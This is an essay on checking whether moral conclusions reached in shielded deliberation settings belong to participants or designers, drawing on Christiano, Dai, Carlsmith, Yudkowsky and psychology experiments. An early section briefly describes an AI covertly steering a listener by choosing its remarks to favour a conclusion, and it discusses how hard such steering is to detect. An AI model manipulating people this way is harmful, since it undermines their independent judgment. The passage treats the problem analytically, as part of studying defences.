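# Checking whether conclusions reached in a protected setting for moral reflection belong to the participants or to its designers

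## What is to be checked

A protected setting for moral reflection shields people from outside persuasion while they think through moral questions. The idea comes from writing about a future with advanced AI. The closest existing equivalents are citizens' assemblies, in which randomly selected members of the public study a political question together and recommend an answer. The designers of a protected setting choose its participants, information, rules, schedule, facilitators and AI tools. Any of these choices may shape the verdict, meaning the moral conclusion that the participants reach. The problem is how to find out whether a verdict belongs to the participants or to the designers when nobody has a correct answer to compare it with.

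### Why anyone would build one

In 2021, Paul Christiano, a researcher who works on making AI systems do what their operators intend, argued for separating moral reflection from conflict. He distinguishes deliberation (people working out what they want, learning from each other, settling disagreements) from competition (making money, running campaigns, buying advertisements, fighting wars). Competition favours whatever ideas help a group win. Christiano expects AI to speed up competition, and he fears that competition will then change people's values in ways they never chose.

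One remedy is to pause competition until people have finished thinking. That would mean halting wars and any economic development that could give someone an advantage later, so Christiano looked for a stopgap. In his proposal, two people, Alice and Bob, deliberate at a human pace while their AI systems compete for them, earning money, fighting and keeping them safe. Once Alice and Bob have a clearer sense of what they want, they tell the systems how to use the influence they have gathered. If the systems can isolate them well enough from the effects of the competition, the result of their deliberation should depend very little on it. He pictured this taking ten years or more, perhaps a generation, and granted in the discussion that such a long period might not be realistic.

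Christiano himself pointed to persuasion as a weak spot. Alice needs other people because they know things she doesn't, and because hearing a view from someone who takes it seriously is part of judging it. But Bob then has a motive to filter what he tells her and to play on her fears. One reader asked how Alice could ever know whether Bob, or an AI acting for him, was arguing in good faith or manipulating her. This reader thought small groups with high mutual trust might still deliberate, but couldn't convey their insights to a world that had stopped believing anyone. Christiano had already written that he wasn't sure there was a clean answer.

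The estimates of how much this matters are guesses without data behind them. Wei Dai, who has argued with Christiano about these questions for years, estimated that people will lose well over half of all potential value by deliberating badly. Christiano guessed that they would lose about 10% through failures that the wisest people alive could avoid, and a further 10% through harder ones. The underlying worry has some experimental support, since *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports shifts in moral judgment that lasted 14 days.

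In a separate exchange, Dai described the attack that troubles him most. An AI imitates an ordinary conversation about ethics, choosing its remarks to lead the listener to a particular conclusion. It makes no threats and tells no lies that a fact-checker could catch; any error is philosophical. Dai considered a defence in which the listener's own AI models what an honest speaker would naturally say and flags everything else. He then objected that honest people change their minds, so the filter would have to predict which changes are honest, and moral progress would come to depend more on what the filters let through than on what anybody thought. The same objection applies to any shield against manipulators, because its maker also decides what gets in.

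### The choices designers cannot avoid

Organisers of citizens' assemblies, which researchers class as deliberative mini-publics, already face this. Saintraint (2026), in *Gatekeepers or Guardians?*, says those in charge must settle the remit, the experts, what people deliberate about, when and how they do it, and how they reach their final recommendations. The list for a protected environment is roughly as follows.

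- Who takes part. A random draw from one country and a panel of volunteers start from different moral views.
- What they read and whom they hear. Somebody has to leave most of the literature out.
- In what order they meet the questions and the arguments.
- Who facilitates, and with what licence to cut a speaker off or bring a quiet one in.
- Which AI tools they use to summarise, search or argue, and who configured those tools.
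- When it ends. A group that is still changing its mind in the last week would perhaps have reached another verdict a month later.

Better designers could not remove any of these flaws. Junius (2025), in *What about elite manipulation in deliberative mini-publics?*, describes a paradox that critics have noticed: the skilled facilitation, briefing material and expert testimony that make good deliberation possible also give powerful outsiders a way to manipulate it. He cites experimental evidence that facilitators can manipulate a discussion in very subtle ways. The people who make these choices can also be close to those in power. In Ireland, the Prime Minister appoints the Chair and the Secretary of each assembly, and Saintraint reports that some observers worry that Chairs shape the outcome through their selection of experts.

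The schedule seems the least likely item on the list to influence the participants' conclusions, so it makes a good test case. Suppose thirty participants must decide whether farming fish is wrong. They start by agreeing that it is wrong if and only if fish can suffer and any animal that can suffer has a claim not to be farmed. They divide like this.

| Participants | Fish can suffer | Animals that can suffer have the claim | Farming fish is wrong |
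|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | yes | yes | yes |
| 10 | yes | no | no |
| 10 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes, 20 to 10 | yes, 20 to 10 | no, 20 to 10 |

One team of designers thinks that people reason best from general premises to particular cases. On Monday its participants vote that fish can suffer, and on Tuesday they vote for the general claim. By Wednesday, it follows from these votes that farming fish is wrong. A second team thinks that abstract principles mislead people until they have looked at a real case, so it starts with fish farming. On Monday its participants vote that farming fish is not wrong, and on Tuesday they accept that fish can suffer. They must then reject the general claim on Wednesday to stay consistent, although twenty of the thirty believe it.

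Both schedules are defensible, and they produce opposite verdicts from the same people. The arithmetic comes from a three-judge court example that List (2002) borrows from legal theory in *A Model of Path-Dependence in Decisions over Multiple Propositions*. List studies decisions made in sequence, where earlier decisions bind later ones. His everyday example is a government that commits itself to low taxes and must then refuse spending it would have approved had spending come up first. He proves that a single person's conclusions can depend on the order only if her views fall short of perfect rationality in certain ways. But with any group procedure of this kind that admits every combination of rational individual views, treats members alike and settles every question put to it, the order will change the outcome for some combinations of views.

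So, as List points out, whoever sets the order can influence the result without changing anyone's views. Nobody in the fish example persuaded anyone, so protection against persuasion would not have prevented it. A real group could reopen Monday's vote once it noticed the clash, but it would then have to give up one of three majority opinions, and how the facilitator presented that choice would also matter.

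### Design influence

Design influence is how much the verdict would have differed if the same people had reflected on the same question in another reasonable environment. Let V(e) be the verdict they reach in environment e, and let e₀ be the environment the designers built. Design influence is then how much V(e) differs from V(e₀) across the other reasonable environments. In the fish example, the difference is as large as possible for a yes-or-no question, because the verdicts are opposite.

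Nobody can observe this counterfactual directly. Participants who have spent a month in one environment bring that experience to the next, so a second run with them would not start from the same point. A check has to use different people who resemble the first group, ideally by assigning participants to environments at random. Even then, two runs of the same environment may produce different conclusions by chance, for example because of who spoke first. A difference between environments is evidence of the environment's influence only if it is larger than the difference between repeated runs of the same environment.

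The definition also holds the participants fixed, so it excludes the first item on the list, who takes part. That seems right to me only as a way to keep the checks separate. A designer who picks participants to favor a conclusion has changed whose verdict it is, and a comparison that uses the same participants will never reveal this. Selection needs its own check, with a fresh draw of participants.

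Only reasonable environments should count in the comparison. If any environment counted, a month of indoctrination would be a fair comparison, and every verdict would fail. Parry, Curato and Dryzek (2025) observe in *How should deliberative mini-publics be governed?* that even ordinary deliberative assemblies, unlike elections, have no generally accepted standards. A workable substitute is to ask people with opposed moral views to approve an environment before anyone knows which verdict it favours, though they could all share a blind spot.

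Psychologists and decision theorists study framing effects, which are related to design influence but narrower. *Framing as Path Dependence* (Gold and List, 2004) defines a framing effect as occurring when someone's choices change with the way a problem is presented. The substance of the problem stays the same, so a change of choice looks like a lapse. Reflection environments may also differ in substance. If one group's reading list includes a good study of pain in fish and another's omits it, the groups' conclusions ought to differ somewhat, and the measured influence would partly reflect better evidence.

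Designers cannot reduce their influence on the conclusions to zero. Every setting takes up questions in some order and ends on some day. If designers refuse to set an agenda, they leave it to the most talkative participant, and that is also a design choice. List's result rules out a group procedure whose outcome never depends on the order of questions, unless the group gives up one of his conditions, for instance by letting some questions go unanswered. Participants also want some of the influence, because reflection should respond to what they read.

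A realistic target is for the verdict to stay the same across changes that reasonable designers disagree about and, where it doesn't, for everyone to know which choice changed it before anybody acts on it. Partial results count too. In the fish example the verdict fails this standard, but the three majorities in the bottom row of the table hold on either schedule, provided someone records them before the earlier votes start to bind. Honest designers could publish those majorities and say that the group had not settled the question.

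### Steering, accident and two kinds of error

Designers may choose a schedule because they want fish farming condemned, or because they learned to run meetings that way. Changing the schedule would have the same effect in either case, so measuring the design's influence cannot reveal the motive. Nor can we infer the motive from who gained. Junius, following earlier work on the capture of public institutions, warns that it is a major assumption to treat those who gain from a policy as the people who designed it, because policies so often have consequences that nobody intended.

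Whether designers intend to steer participants still affects how to check for steering. A designer who does intend it can lean the same way at every choice while keeping each choice defensible on its own, and can study the check in advance. Christiano's answer to Dai considers a manipulator who thinks of several natural remarks and always sends the one that most favours conclusion X. A defender of equal ability can see that each remark favours X, and after a while will notice that the errors all lean one way. But the defender may be unable to tell manipulation from a discussion that is moving towards X for good reasons, because only the manipulator saw the unsent remarks. Christiano thought this problem arises mainly where the right conclusion depends on things that other people know and the defender doesn't. The way a protected environment is set up puts its participants in that position.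 Comparison environments help by showing what other designers would have put in the same place, which reveals some of the unsent remarks.

A check can wrongly pass a steered verdict. For example, two teams may both begin with general premises because they trained under the same people. If both groups then condemn fish farming, their agreement looks like confirmation. A check can also wrongly reject a sound verdict because the comparison environment was worse. If the second team crammed everything into one afternoon and never got to the evidence on pain, its group might disagree with the first, and the disagreement would be wrongly blamed on the first team's more careful environment.

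The check can pass a steered verdict or fail a sound one, and guarding against either error tends to make the other more likely. More varied comparison environments make a shared slant easier to detect, but they also make it more likely that one of the environments is simply bad. Which error is worse depends on what happens next. Christiano thought that the first of his two 10% losses came mainly from people permanently locking in a poor view, and if a verdict is about to become irreversible, passing a steered one is plainly worse. A sound verdict that fails can usually be checked again. But if any disagreement is enough to fail a verdict, anyone willing to build a bad environment on purpose can block it.

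### No known temperature

Checking a group's moral conclusions would be far easier with a known correct answer to compare them against. A thermometer should read zero in melting ice, but there is no comparable test for a moral conclusion. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that there may be no independent fact about a person's idealized values for such a test to reveal. Dai noted that manipulation is easy to practise because success is easy to measure by whether the target now accepts the view. Someone checking for manipulation has no such measure. If a group leaves its environment convinced that fish farming is wrong, the conviction alone doesn't show whether the participants learned something or the schedule led them to that view.

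Thermometry itself began without trustworthy references, which is somewhat encouraging. Even choosing fixed points, such as the zero of the Celsius scale, involved complex empirical considerations, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Measurement in Science*. In the nineteenth century, the physicist Victor Regnault compared thermometers with one another. As Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* recounts, mercury thermometers made with different kinds of glass differed by more than 5°C at high temperatures, while air thermometers filled at different densities agreed to within about 0.3°C. Regnault had shown that the mercury thermometers could not all be correct, though he had not shown that the air thermometers were.

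The Cosmos Institute's *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?* describes a similar comparison already under way for chatbots. DeliberationBench compares the influence of AI models on people's opinions with that of deliberative polls, in which a sample of the public gives its opinions before and after organised discussion. But people designed those polls too. Such comparisons can show that an environment's conclusions change with details that shouldn't matter. They are much weaker evidence that an environment is sound, because processes with the same flaw would also agree with each other.

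## Why there is no answer key: Carlsmith's argument about idealized values

In a 2021 essay, Joe Carlsmith argues that there is no single answer to what a person would value after thinking under ideal conditions, and that the person may have to choose among several answers instead of discovering the right one. This is a problem for a popular theory of value, which assumes that there is such an answer and which Carlsmith had treated as his best guess. The physicists who compared thermometers assumed that there was a temperature to measure, but if Carlsmith is right, participants in a protected setting may sometimes have no correct verdict to find.

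### Ideal reflection as a standard

Carlsmith calls the theory idealizing subjectivism. It holds that something is valuable for a person if and only if she would favour it after some idealization, and that it is valuable because she would. An idealization is a process, real or imagined, that turns her present attitudes into the ones she ought to go by. Candidates include learning all the facts, imagining them vividly, losing one's biases, and arguing for a very long time with copies of oneself.

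The word "because" separates this theory from moral realism, the view that moral truths hold regardless of what anyone thinks. A realist can agree that ideal thinkers would find those truths, but an idealizing subjectivist holds that the ideal thinker's attitudes are what make something valuable.

The theory appeals to people who doubt moral realism but still think they can be wrong about their own values. In one of Carlsmith's examples, Alfred wants his puppy to be happy, but the puppy is really a robot that feels nothing. In another, Giovanni thinks it is wrong to let a child drown to save an expensive suit but fine to buy the suit instead of giving the money to save a distant child, and he sees no morally relevant difference between the cases. If he had to give up one of these three beliefs, he would give up the last.

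Alfred is simply wrong about the facts, whereas Giovanni may have all his facts right and still have to decide, through reflection, which of his convictions to keep. Moral questions usually involve both kinds of problem. Participants are in Alfred's position when they learn how a fish's nerves work. They are in Giovanni's position when they then ask what people owe to animals that can suffer, and designers have the most room to shape the verdict on that second question.

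### Critics of the ideal adviser

Philosophers had tried to define a person's good in this way long before Carlsmith. Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*, examines Richard Brandt's proposal that "good" should mean what someone would desire after "cognitive psychotherapy". The patient draws on the science of his day, publicly available evidence and logic to picture, vividly and repeatedly, any information that could change particular desires. Brandt called this reflection value-free. Loeb (1995) quotes Peter Railton's related definition, in which a person's good is what he would want himself to want if he knew everything about himself and his circumstances and reasoned without error.

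Velleman and Loeb doubted that anyone could hold the required information, as did Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, and Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*. The ideal adviser would need to know exactly what every possible life is like from the inside. In Sobel's example, someone who has had many kisses can no longer experience another as a first kiss, so no adviser can compare all the first kisses she might have had. Participants in a protected environment have a milder form of this problem, because earlier experiences change how they judge later ones. Somebody who has spent a week on the case against fish farming cannot then hear the case for it with a fresh mind.

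Enoch (2005), in *Why idealize?*, asks why a subjectivist should want to improve on people's present attitudes at all. He compares idealization to changing the battery in a watch. A new battery makes sense because the time doesn't depend on the watch. If the time were whatever the watch showed, every reading would be right and a new battery would add nothing. Likewise, if whatever verdict a protected environment produces is right by definition, nobody has a reason to improve or check the environment.

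Sobel (2009) replies in *Subjectivism and Idealization* that there is something to get right, namely what the options are actually like. Suppose an expert wants to find out which ice cream somebody likes best. She has the taster cleanse his palate between samples, makes sure he is equally hungry for each, and varies the order in case leftover toothpaste spoils the first one. She can run the test double-blind, without knowing or wanting any particular answer. The procedure can be better or worse even though nobody has a list of correct favourites.

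This is the most useful idea in the dispute for anyone designing a protected environment. But Sobel was defending a theory of what is good for a person, and he concedes that subjectivism is far more contentious beyond matters of taste. Even a perfect forecast of what farmed fish feel would not settle what people owe them. The argument with Enoch continued in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

Enoch and other critics suspected that idealizers choose their ideal conditions to yield answers they already want. Sobel finds this implausible, because nobody knows much about what a fully informed person would want, and someone rigging a procedure would pick a more predictable one. That defence works for imaginary advisers but not for the designers of a real environment, who can run a pilot, see which way the participants lean and change the reading list.

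### Why full information is not enough

Carlsmith's argument still applies even to someone who could take in every fact. He imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. This "galaxy Joe" shows him an ideal world full of tiny mirrored machines that bounce light around in complicated patterns, computing something humans have no concept of. The computation probably isn't conscious. Galaxy Joe says that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a ridiculously serious mistake. Carlsmith can't tell whether galaxy Joe has seen something precious or gone badly wrong. He can't decide by consulting his own true values, because according to the theory, galaxy Joe's attitudes determine them.

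There may also be many galaxy Joes who disagree. Path dependence means reaching a different conclusion because one met the same considerations in a different order. Carlsmith suspects that reading a certain novel before having a certain experience, rather than after, may leave a person with very different values, even if they eventually learn everything either way. The order here changes people's views, whereas the schedule in the fish example changed only the outcome.

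More facts won't settle the matter if, as many subjectivists believe, facts alone never determine what a person should want for its own sake. Someone also has to choose rules for resolving conflicts among her values. One candidate is reflective equilibrium, in which she adjusts her general principles and her judgments about particular cases until they fit together. But she must still decide how much to give up for a simpler theory. If she instead imagines a parliament representing her conflicting views, she must choose its voting rule. She also needs a reason to trust what she thinks when calm over what she thinks when agitated. Carlsmith argues that any way of making these choices brings in values that the facts don't supply. Designers of a protected environment make the same choices whenever they write its rules.

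Two of Carlsmith's cases show how hard it is to tell insight from what he calls mind-hacking. In the first, a novel regularly turns its readers into egoists, although it contains no falsehoods or logical errors. An altruist learns that it would convert her too, and it is unclear whether her ideal reflection should include reading it. In the second, people who spend time in a bliss machine come to think that such time is the highest good. The machine works through strong reward signals, which are the same in kind as those of travel or love. A person who now cares more about other things learns that she would agree with them after trying it.

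In both cases, she can predict the change and knows she would approve of it afterwards. She cannot tell from either fact whether she would have discovered something or lost something.

### Tests for telling insight from mind-hacking

One test is whether the method could have persuaded the person of any conclusion. If an orator can persuade audiences of whatever he likes, his success in persuading them of a particular conclusion is no evidence for it. This test could be run in a protected environment by asking the facilitators to lead some groups towards condemning fish farming and others towards accepting it. If each group reaches the conclusion its facilitators were aiming for, their technique is too powerful to trust.

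The egoist novel passes this test because a different message in its place would not have the same effect. Some influences that most people accept fail it. A child who grew up elsewhere would have become attached to a different home town, but few people would call the attachment brainwashing. An idealizing subjectivist also can't use the usual objection to all-purpose persuasion, that it doesn't track the truth, when the persuasion is about values. So the test detects some kinds of manipulation, but passing it is little evidence that an influence isn't manipulative.

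Another option is to ask people now which kind of reflection they trust. This respects the participants, but many have no settled opinion about method, and their choice might depend on the weather or on what they read last. It also lets their opinions about method override everything else they care about. Above all, it assumes they can't be wrong about the method. Suppose a person endorses some way of reflecting and then learns that it would make her abandon a value she cherishes. Carlsmith thinks she can reasonably count this against the method. Some people would also choose a process that locks in their present beliefs before they have learned much.

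This complicates the idea of having people with opposed moral views approve an environment in advance. They cannot correct a mistake in the design if their approval is final, but if they can withdraw it after seeing the verdict, the losing side will be tempted to find fault with the design because it dislikes the result. A compromise would let them withdraw approval only if someone on the other side also recognises the fault they name.

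Self-ratification moves the test to the end of the process, checking whether the changed person approves of what changed her. Carlsmith calls this "too cheap", because somebody brainwashed into caring only about making paperclips would approve of the brainwashing for giving her that goal. So participants' endorsement of their verdict at the end can't by itself rule out steering, although experiments can show what else it reveals.

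He also considers adding more checks, such as having ten copies of a person think for a thousand years while ten more copies approve every step. But however large he makes the process, a larger one might expose a mistake it missed. He says this problem arises for a process meant to define value. It doesn't prevent people with limited time from finding a process they would trust more than their present selves. Designers of real environments can therefore stop checking somewhere, as long as they claim only to have done better than the alternatives.

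The remaining hope is that verdicts from different environments or starting views will converge, meaning that they agree by a standard fixed beforehand. Carlsmith treats whether this happens as an empirical question and guesses that individual thinkers would be fairly sensitive to where they start. Simulated reflection can explore when they are. He still expects partial agreement. None of his plausible ideal selves wants to torture cats or devote the world's resources to eating bricks, even if they disagree about stranger things. A protected environment might likewise give a reliable answer to a broad question and an arbitrary answer to a narrow one.

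Some people think it is safe to assume convergence. If all good reflection leads to the same conclusions, they would lose something by ignoring that, and if it doesn't, no outcome is better than another, so they lose nothing by assuming it does. One commenter on the essay objected that this holds only for people whose values are still unformed. Someone with firm convictions could end up giving up a cause she thinks worth fighting for because of a fairly arbitrary procedure.

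Carlsmith ends up treating his idealized selves as advisers he can defer to or refuse. He thinks he wouldn't have to obey them even if they all agreed completely. By the same reasoning, the verdict reached in a protected environment is advice, and people deciding whether to take it would want to know how much of it came from the designers.

### Yudkowsky's three measures

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, had already tried to turn idealization into a plan. He proposed that a very powerful AI work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and had grown up further together. The AI would act where these extrapolated wishes agreed. He named three ways the extrapolation could go badly, and all three can also occur in a protected environment.

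- *Spread* is unpredictability in what someone would want. If the same people in the same environment could easily have reached another verdict, the spread is large. Repeated runs with similar people can estimate it.
- *Muddle* is self-contradiction. Yudkowsky's example is a man who won't want a banana if he gets one and will complain if he doesn't. The fish group is muddled as a group, because its majorities accept both premises and reject the conclusion.
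- *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as he is now, and how shaky the steps to it were. At a short distance he would readily agree once he heard the explanation. At a long distance he would find the result incomprehensible.

If spread and muddle became too great, the young AI would leave the question open, call a programmer or shut down safely rather than guess. Yudkowsky also wanted distant future selves to have more power to forbid things than to demand them, although later in the same paper he moved this rule out of the core design. Designers of a protected environment could borrow both ideas. They could publish "no settled verdict" as a result, and ask for stronger evidence before anyone acts on a verdict that the participants would not have understood when they arrived. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, derives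 a similar limit from Railton's definition: what a fully informed self could reasonably want a person to want depends on what that self could reliably convey to her.

Conclusions far from the participants' original views don't prove that the designers steered the reflection. Yudkowsky considers a Last Judge, a broad-minded person who would look at the outcome in advance and answer only yes or no. He then imagines showing the America of 2000 to Americans of 1800, and thinks even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage. A Last Judge could likewise recoil from moral progress and veto it.

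Yudkowsky acknowledged that designers could influence the outcome, since different reasonable starting definitions might lead to different end points, each best by its own standard. He also noted that handing the decision to humanity is itself a decision. He called it gerrymandering to try one design after another until the programmers liked the result. He would allow them about three tries, which he counted as 1.6 bits of influence over the future (the base-2 logarithm of three). Sixteen tries would give them four bits, as much as deciding four yes-or-no questions.

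The same arithmetic applies to a protected environment. Suppose each reasonable design has a 20% chance of leading its participants to condemn fish farming, and the results are independent. Designers who want this verdict, and who can quietly discard the other results, have a 49% chance (1 − 0.8³) of getting it at least once in three tries and a 97% chance in sixteen. The environment they publish might look impeccable, so a check has to cover the abandoned pilots as well, which means registering every run before it starts.

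### What a check would establish

How to interpret a check's result depends partly on what a moral verdict is. Moral realism, idealizing subjectivism and pure proceduralism each give a different answer. Pure proceduralism comes from the political philosopher John Rawls, who observed in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that some procedures have no independent standard of success. If people freely make a series of fair bets, the final distribution of money is fair whatever it turns out to be. A pure proceduralist about moral reflection thinks that a fair process likewise makes its verdict right.

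| View | What the verdict is | If it holds across reasonable environments | If it changes with the environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral realism | An attempt to find a truth | One source of error is less likely | At least one group reached a false answer |
| Idealizing subjectivism | An estimate of what the participants would value after ideal reflection | They probably have a settled value, within the range of environments tried | Either an environment was bad or they have no settled value |
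| Pure proceduralism | The result of a process whose fairness makes it right | Little, since fairness never required agreement | Nothing is wrong if each process was fair |

Critics can complain that none of these views can be tested. A realist's best reply is to compare groups as Regnault compared thermometers. If one group concludes that fish farming is wrong and another that it is permissible, they can't both be right. The harder problem is an error that every environment shares, since comparing groups wouldn't reveal it. Carlsmith asks why human moral beliefs should match moral facts that lie outside the natural world, and he thinks realists have almost nothing to say except that mathematics may face the same difficulty. Wei Dai replied that this is weak evidence against realism, because humans may not yet be clever enough to have found the answer. That is a reasonable defence of realism,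 but it doesn't help anyone check a verdict now, because without knowing how reflection connects to truth, we can't tell which environments have that connection.

An idealizing subjectivist can say her view predicts that if people have settled values on some question, accurate information should lead them to similar verdicts, even when different staff present it in different orders. To test this, she has to say beforehand which environments count as reasonable. Otherwise she can explain away any failure by declaring afterwards that one of the environments was bad. Even then, she can't tell from a failed prediction whether the participants have settled values that one environment obscured or have no settled values.

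The pure proceduralist, who accepts whatever result a fair process produces, has the easiest reply. Observers can check whether the organisers followed their published rules and gave both sides equal time. The process does have to be carried out, since nobody can work out the fair result of a series of bets without playing them. But what counts as fair is itself a moral question without an answer key. One helpful exercise, from Yudkowsky, is to work out what advice you would give to programmers whose morals you find abhorrent, and then follow it yourself.

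In the fish example, both schedules treat all thirty participants alike, so a pure proceduralist might accept either verdict. But designers who know which verdict each schedule will produce can decide the question by choosing between two fair processes. The proceduralist should therefore care how they chose the schedule, and might want them to draw lots. People who never took part also have a complaint. Murphy (1999) notes a similar objection to Rawls's theory of justice, that decisions made by imaginary contractors may not bind actual people.

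Carlsmith once hoped to set such differences aside, because reflecting as well as possible seemed sensible whether it would find a moral truth, define what is valuable for him, or merely be the best anyone could do. He became less confident when he saw that "reflecting as well as possible" could mean more than one procedure. Realists, subjectivists and proceduralists can still all accept a measurement showing that changing the schedule changed the verdict, even if they disagree about whether it matters.

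### Borrowing methods that work elsewhere

Carlsmith credits Nick Beckstead with a proposal that uses known answers from other fields. People can evaluate how accurate standards of reasoning are in physics, mathematics and statistics, so Beckstead suggests balancing theory against intuition about values in the way that succeeds in those fields. On this view, if good scientists are right to favour simple theories, moral thinkers should favour them too.

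Carlsmith asks why a method that works in science should also be used for values. Simplicity is a virtue in science, he supposes, because the truth about the world is often simple. That reason doesn't apply to values if there is no independent truth about them. A person could use the accurate method where accuracy is possible and a different one for her values. She might reply that she wants to reason about values the way she reasons about physics, but then her justification for the method is her preference, not its success in physics.

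The objection is sound against using science to define correct moral reflection, but weaker against the more modest aim of using it to find faulty environments. Designers could do this without a theory of value. They could give participants a factual question with a known but unfamiliar answer, such as whether a drug worked in a trial they have never heard of. Half the groups would hear the favourable expert first and half would hear her last. If the order changes what the groups conclude, or if the AI tool's summaries lead them away from the answer, the environment has a defect that could also affect moral questions.

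A good result would mean much less. Designers who want fish farming condemned have no reason to steer participants on a drug trial, so they can be fair about it. Evidence also helps correct people's mistakes on a factual question, so an environment that looks stable there might still sway their conclusions when no such evidence exists.

How much a good record matters also depends on one's view of morality. It should reassure a realist only if people find moral truths with the same abilities they use to find facts. A subjectivist of Sobel's kind would value it for the factual part of reflection, because it suggests that participants will understand what they are choosing between. In the fish example, a good record would be a reason to trust how the environment handles the question of whether fish can suffer. When participants consider whether animals that can suffer have a claim not to be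 farmed, it would show at most that the environment is unlikely to have misled them about the facts.

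## Asking the participants whether the verdict is theirs

The simplest check is to ask the participants whether the conclusions are their own, first during the process, again once they know how the designers set it up, and again after they have gone home. A yes proves little by itself because, as Carlsmith points out, brainwashed people approve of their brainwashing. A yes would still be decent evidence if people usually noticed when something had changed their moral views, and psychologists have tested whether they do.

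### Swapped answers on a moral survey

In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) recruited 160 people in a park for a short survey on moral questions. About half rated general principles, and the rest rated issues then in the Swedish news, such as whether governments should monitor email and internet traffic to fight crime and terrorism. Participants rated each statement from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree).

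The clipboard was a magician's prop. Some of the statements were on a slip of paper lightly glued to the first page. When a participant folded that page over the back of the clipboard, the slip stuck to stronger glue there and stayed behind, uncovering statements with the opposite meaning. The ratings hadn't moved, so someone who had given an 8 to forbidding surveillance would turn back to find an 8 beside a statement in favour of allowing it. The experimenter then asked the participant to read out and explain three answers, two of which now meant the reverse of what they had intended.

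Among the participants, 69% accepted at least one of the two reversals. This count is cautious because the researchers treated a reversal as detected even if the participant said only after seeing the trick that something had felt wrong. Three raters then read transcripts of the explanations without knowing the original answers. They unanimously judged 53% of the participants to have argued for the opposite of their own view at least once.

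People had opinions on these topics. The undetected reversals shifted their ratings by an average of 4.4 points on the nine-point scale, and nearly a third of the reversals of the most extreme ratings went unnoticed. People who said they held strong moral opinions were no better at noticing reversals than anyone else. Politically active participants noticed more often when the statements concerned current issues than when they were abstract principles.

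How people reacted when they noticed matters more for a protected environment. They said they must have misread the question or marked the wrong end of the scale, and almost nobody suspected the survey. If a facilitator misreported Monday's vote on whether fish can suffer, the designers might hear a few apologetic corrections and no complaints, so it would be worth logging every correction and its direction. Honest mistakes should go in both directions, so if nearly all the corrections point away from one verdict, an outsider should find out why.

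Psychologists call this failure to notice choice blindness. In the first experiment on it, people chose the more attractive of two faces and sometimes received the other one. According to *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, 87% of those swaps went undetected at the time, and 70% remained undetected after the experiment. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, write that the effect has been replicated in various domains but many questions about it remain open. They note that people can come to like the swapped option more within seconds. If that happens with moral views too, asking participants to defend a verdict could strengthen their attachment to it.

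The 69% may not carry over to a protected environment. The survey was short, and nothing depended on it. After each reading, the experimenter summed up the answer in a question ("so you do agree that...?"), and some people may have found it easier to go along than to contradict the experimenter. Hall and colleagues tried to prevent this by saying that they had no moral agenda and wouldn't judge anyone's opinions. They also thought that people who had secretly noticed the change would not have looked so surprised at the end. Even so, participants who had argued about fish farming for a month would presumably notice if someone swapped their conclusion.

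Participants in a protected environment would be much less likely to notice that the designers had left a study off the reading list. In the park, each participant had an earlier answer to compare with the altered one, and most still missed a reversal. Nobody in a protected environment has a record of what they would have concluded from a different reading list.

The experiment also weakens a common reason for trusting a verdict, that the participants can explain it well. The raters could roughly reconstruct people's altered ratings from their explanations alone. People had therefore given reasons that fit a view they had never expressed, so a fluent explanation doesn't show where a view came from. Hall and colleagues don't conclude that such attitudes are unreal, since that would mean half of Sweden has no opinion on the country's most prominent moral controversies. They suggest that some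 of this flexibility may be a healthy openness to change.

### Order effects among moral philosophers

People who think about moral questions for a living might do better. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman tested this with the trolley problem, in which a runaway boxcar will kill five people unless someone intervenes. In Switch, a bystander can divert it to a side track, where it will kill one person. In Push, the only way to stop it is to shove a heavy man into its path. Most people think pushing is worse. But people who read Push first tend to judge Switch more harshly than they otherwise would, and many rate the two acts as equally bad.

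*Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2012) found that the order of the scenarios influenced professional philosophers about as much as it influenced two comparison groups. The order also seemed to affect which principles the philosophers endorsed. The doctrine of double effect holds that harming someone as a means to a good end is worse than harming them as a foreseen side effect, which would explain why pushing is worse. *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (Schwitzgebel, 2012) reports that 62% of philosophers endorsed the doctrine if they had read Switch first and 46% if they had read Push first. When the experimenters also varied the order of a second pair of scenarios, about moral luck, the figures were 70% and 28%. All the philosophers had read every version of each scenario before they answered.

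In a follow-up, *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman tried to make the effect disappear. They compared 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy to 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Some participants read Drop, a variant of Push in which a lever drops the victim into the boxcar's path. The table shows the share who rated the harmful act and Switch as morally equivalent.

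| Respondents and scenarios | Switch first | Switch second |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone, Push and Switch | 24% | 45% |
| Everyone, Drop and Switch | 46% | 70% |
| Ethics specialists, either pair | 26% | 56% |
| All other philosophers, either pair | 42% | 52% |

The shift looks larger among the ethics specialists, but the comparison included only 99 of them, and the difference from other philosophers could be chance. Philosophers who claimed expertise on these problems were just as susceptible, as were those who said they had held a stable opinion before the study. Asking participants whether they held a view all along may therefore not show whether the setting influenced it.

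The experimenters asked half the respondents to reflect by considering arguments on both sides and different ways of describing the case, and made them wait fifteen seconds before answering. These respondents spent a median of 98 seconds on the first scenario, compared with 49 for the others. Only 39% of them rated the pair as equivalent, compared with 54% of the others, so reflection did change their judgments. But the experimenters found no sign that it reduced the effect of order.

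The wording of the options also affected people's answers. Respondents read about a disaster expected to kill hundreds and chose between saving a fixed number of people and gambling on saving all or none. Among philosophers, 79% took the gamble when the options described how many would die, and 32% did when the same options described how many would be saved. The figures for the other academics were 83% and 43%. Some psychologists argue that this isn't a mistake, since "200 people will be saved" could mean at least 200. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that, if so, the wording should have had the same effect on the second scenario people read, but answers there moved closer to an even split.

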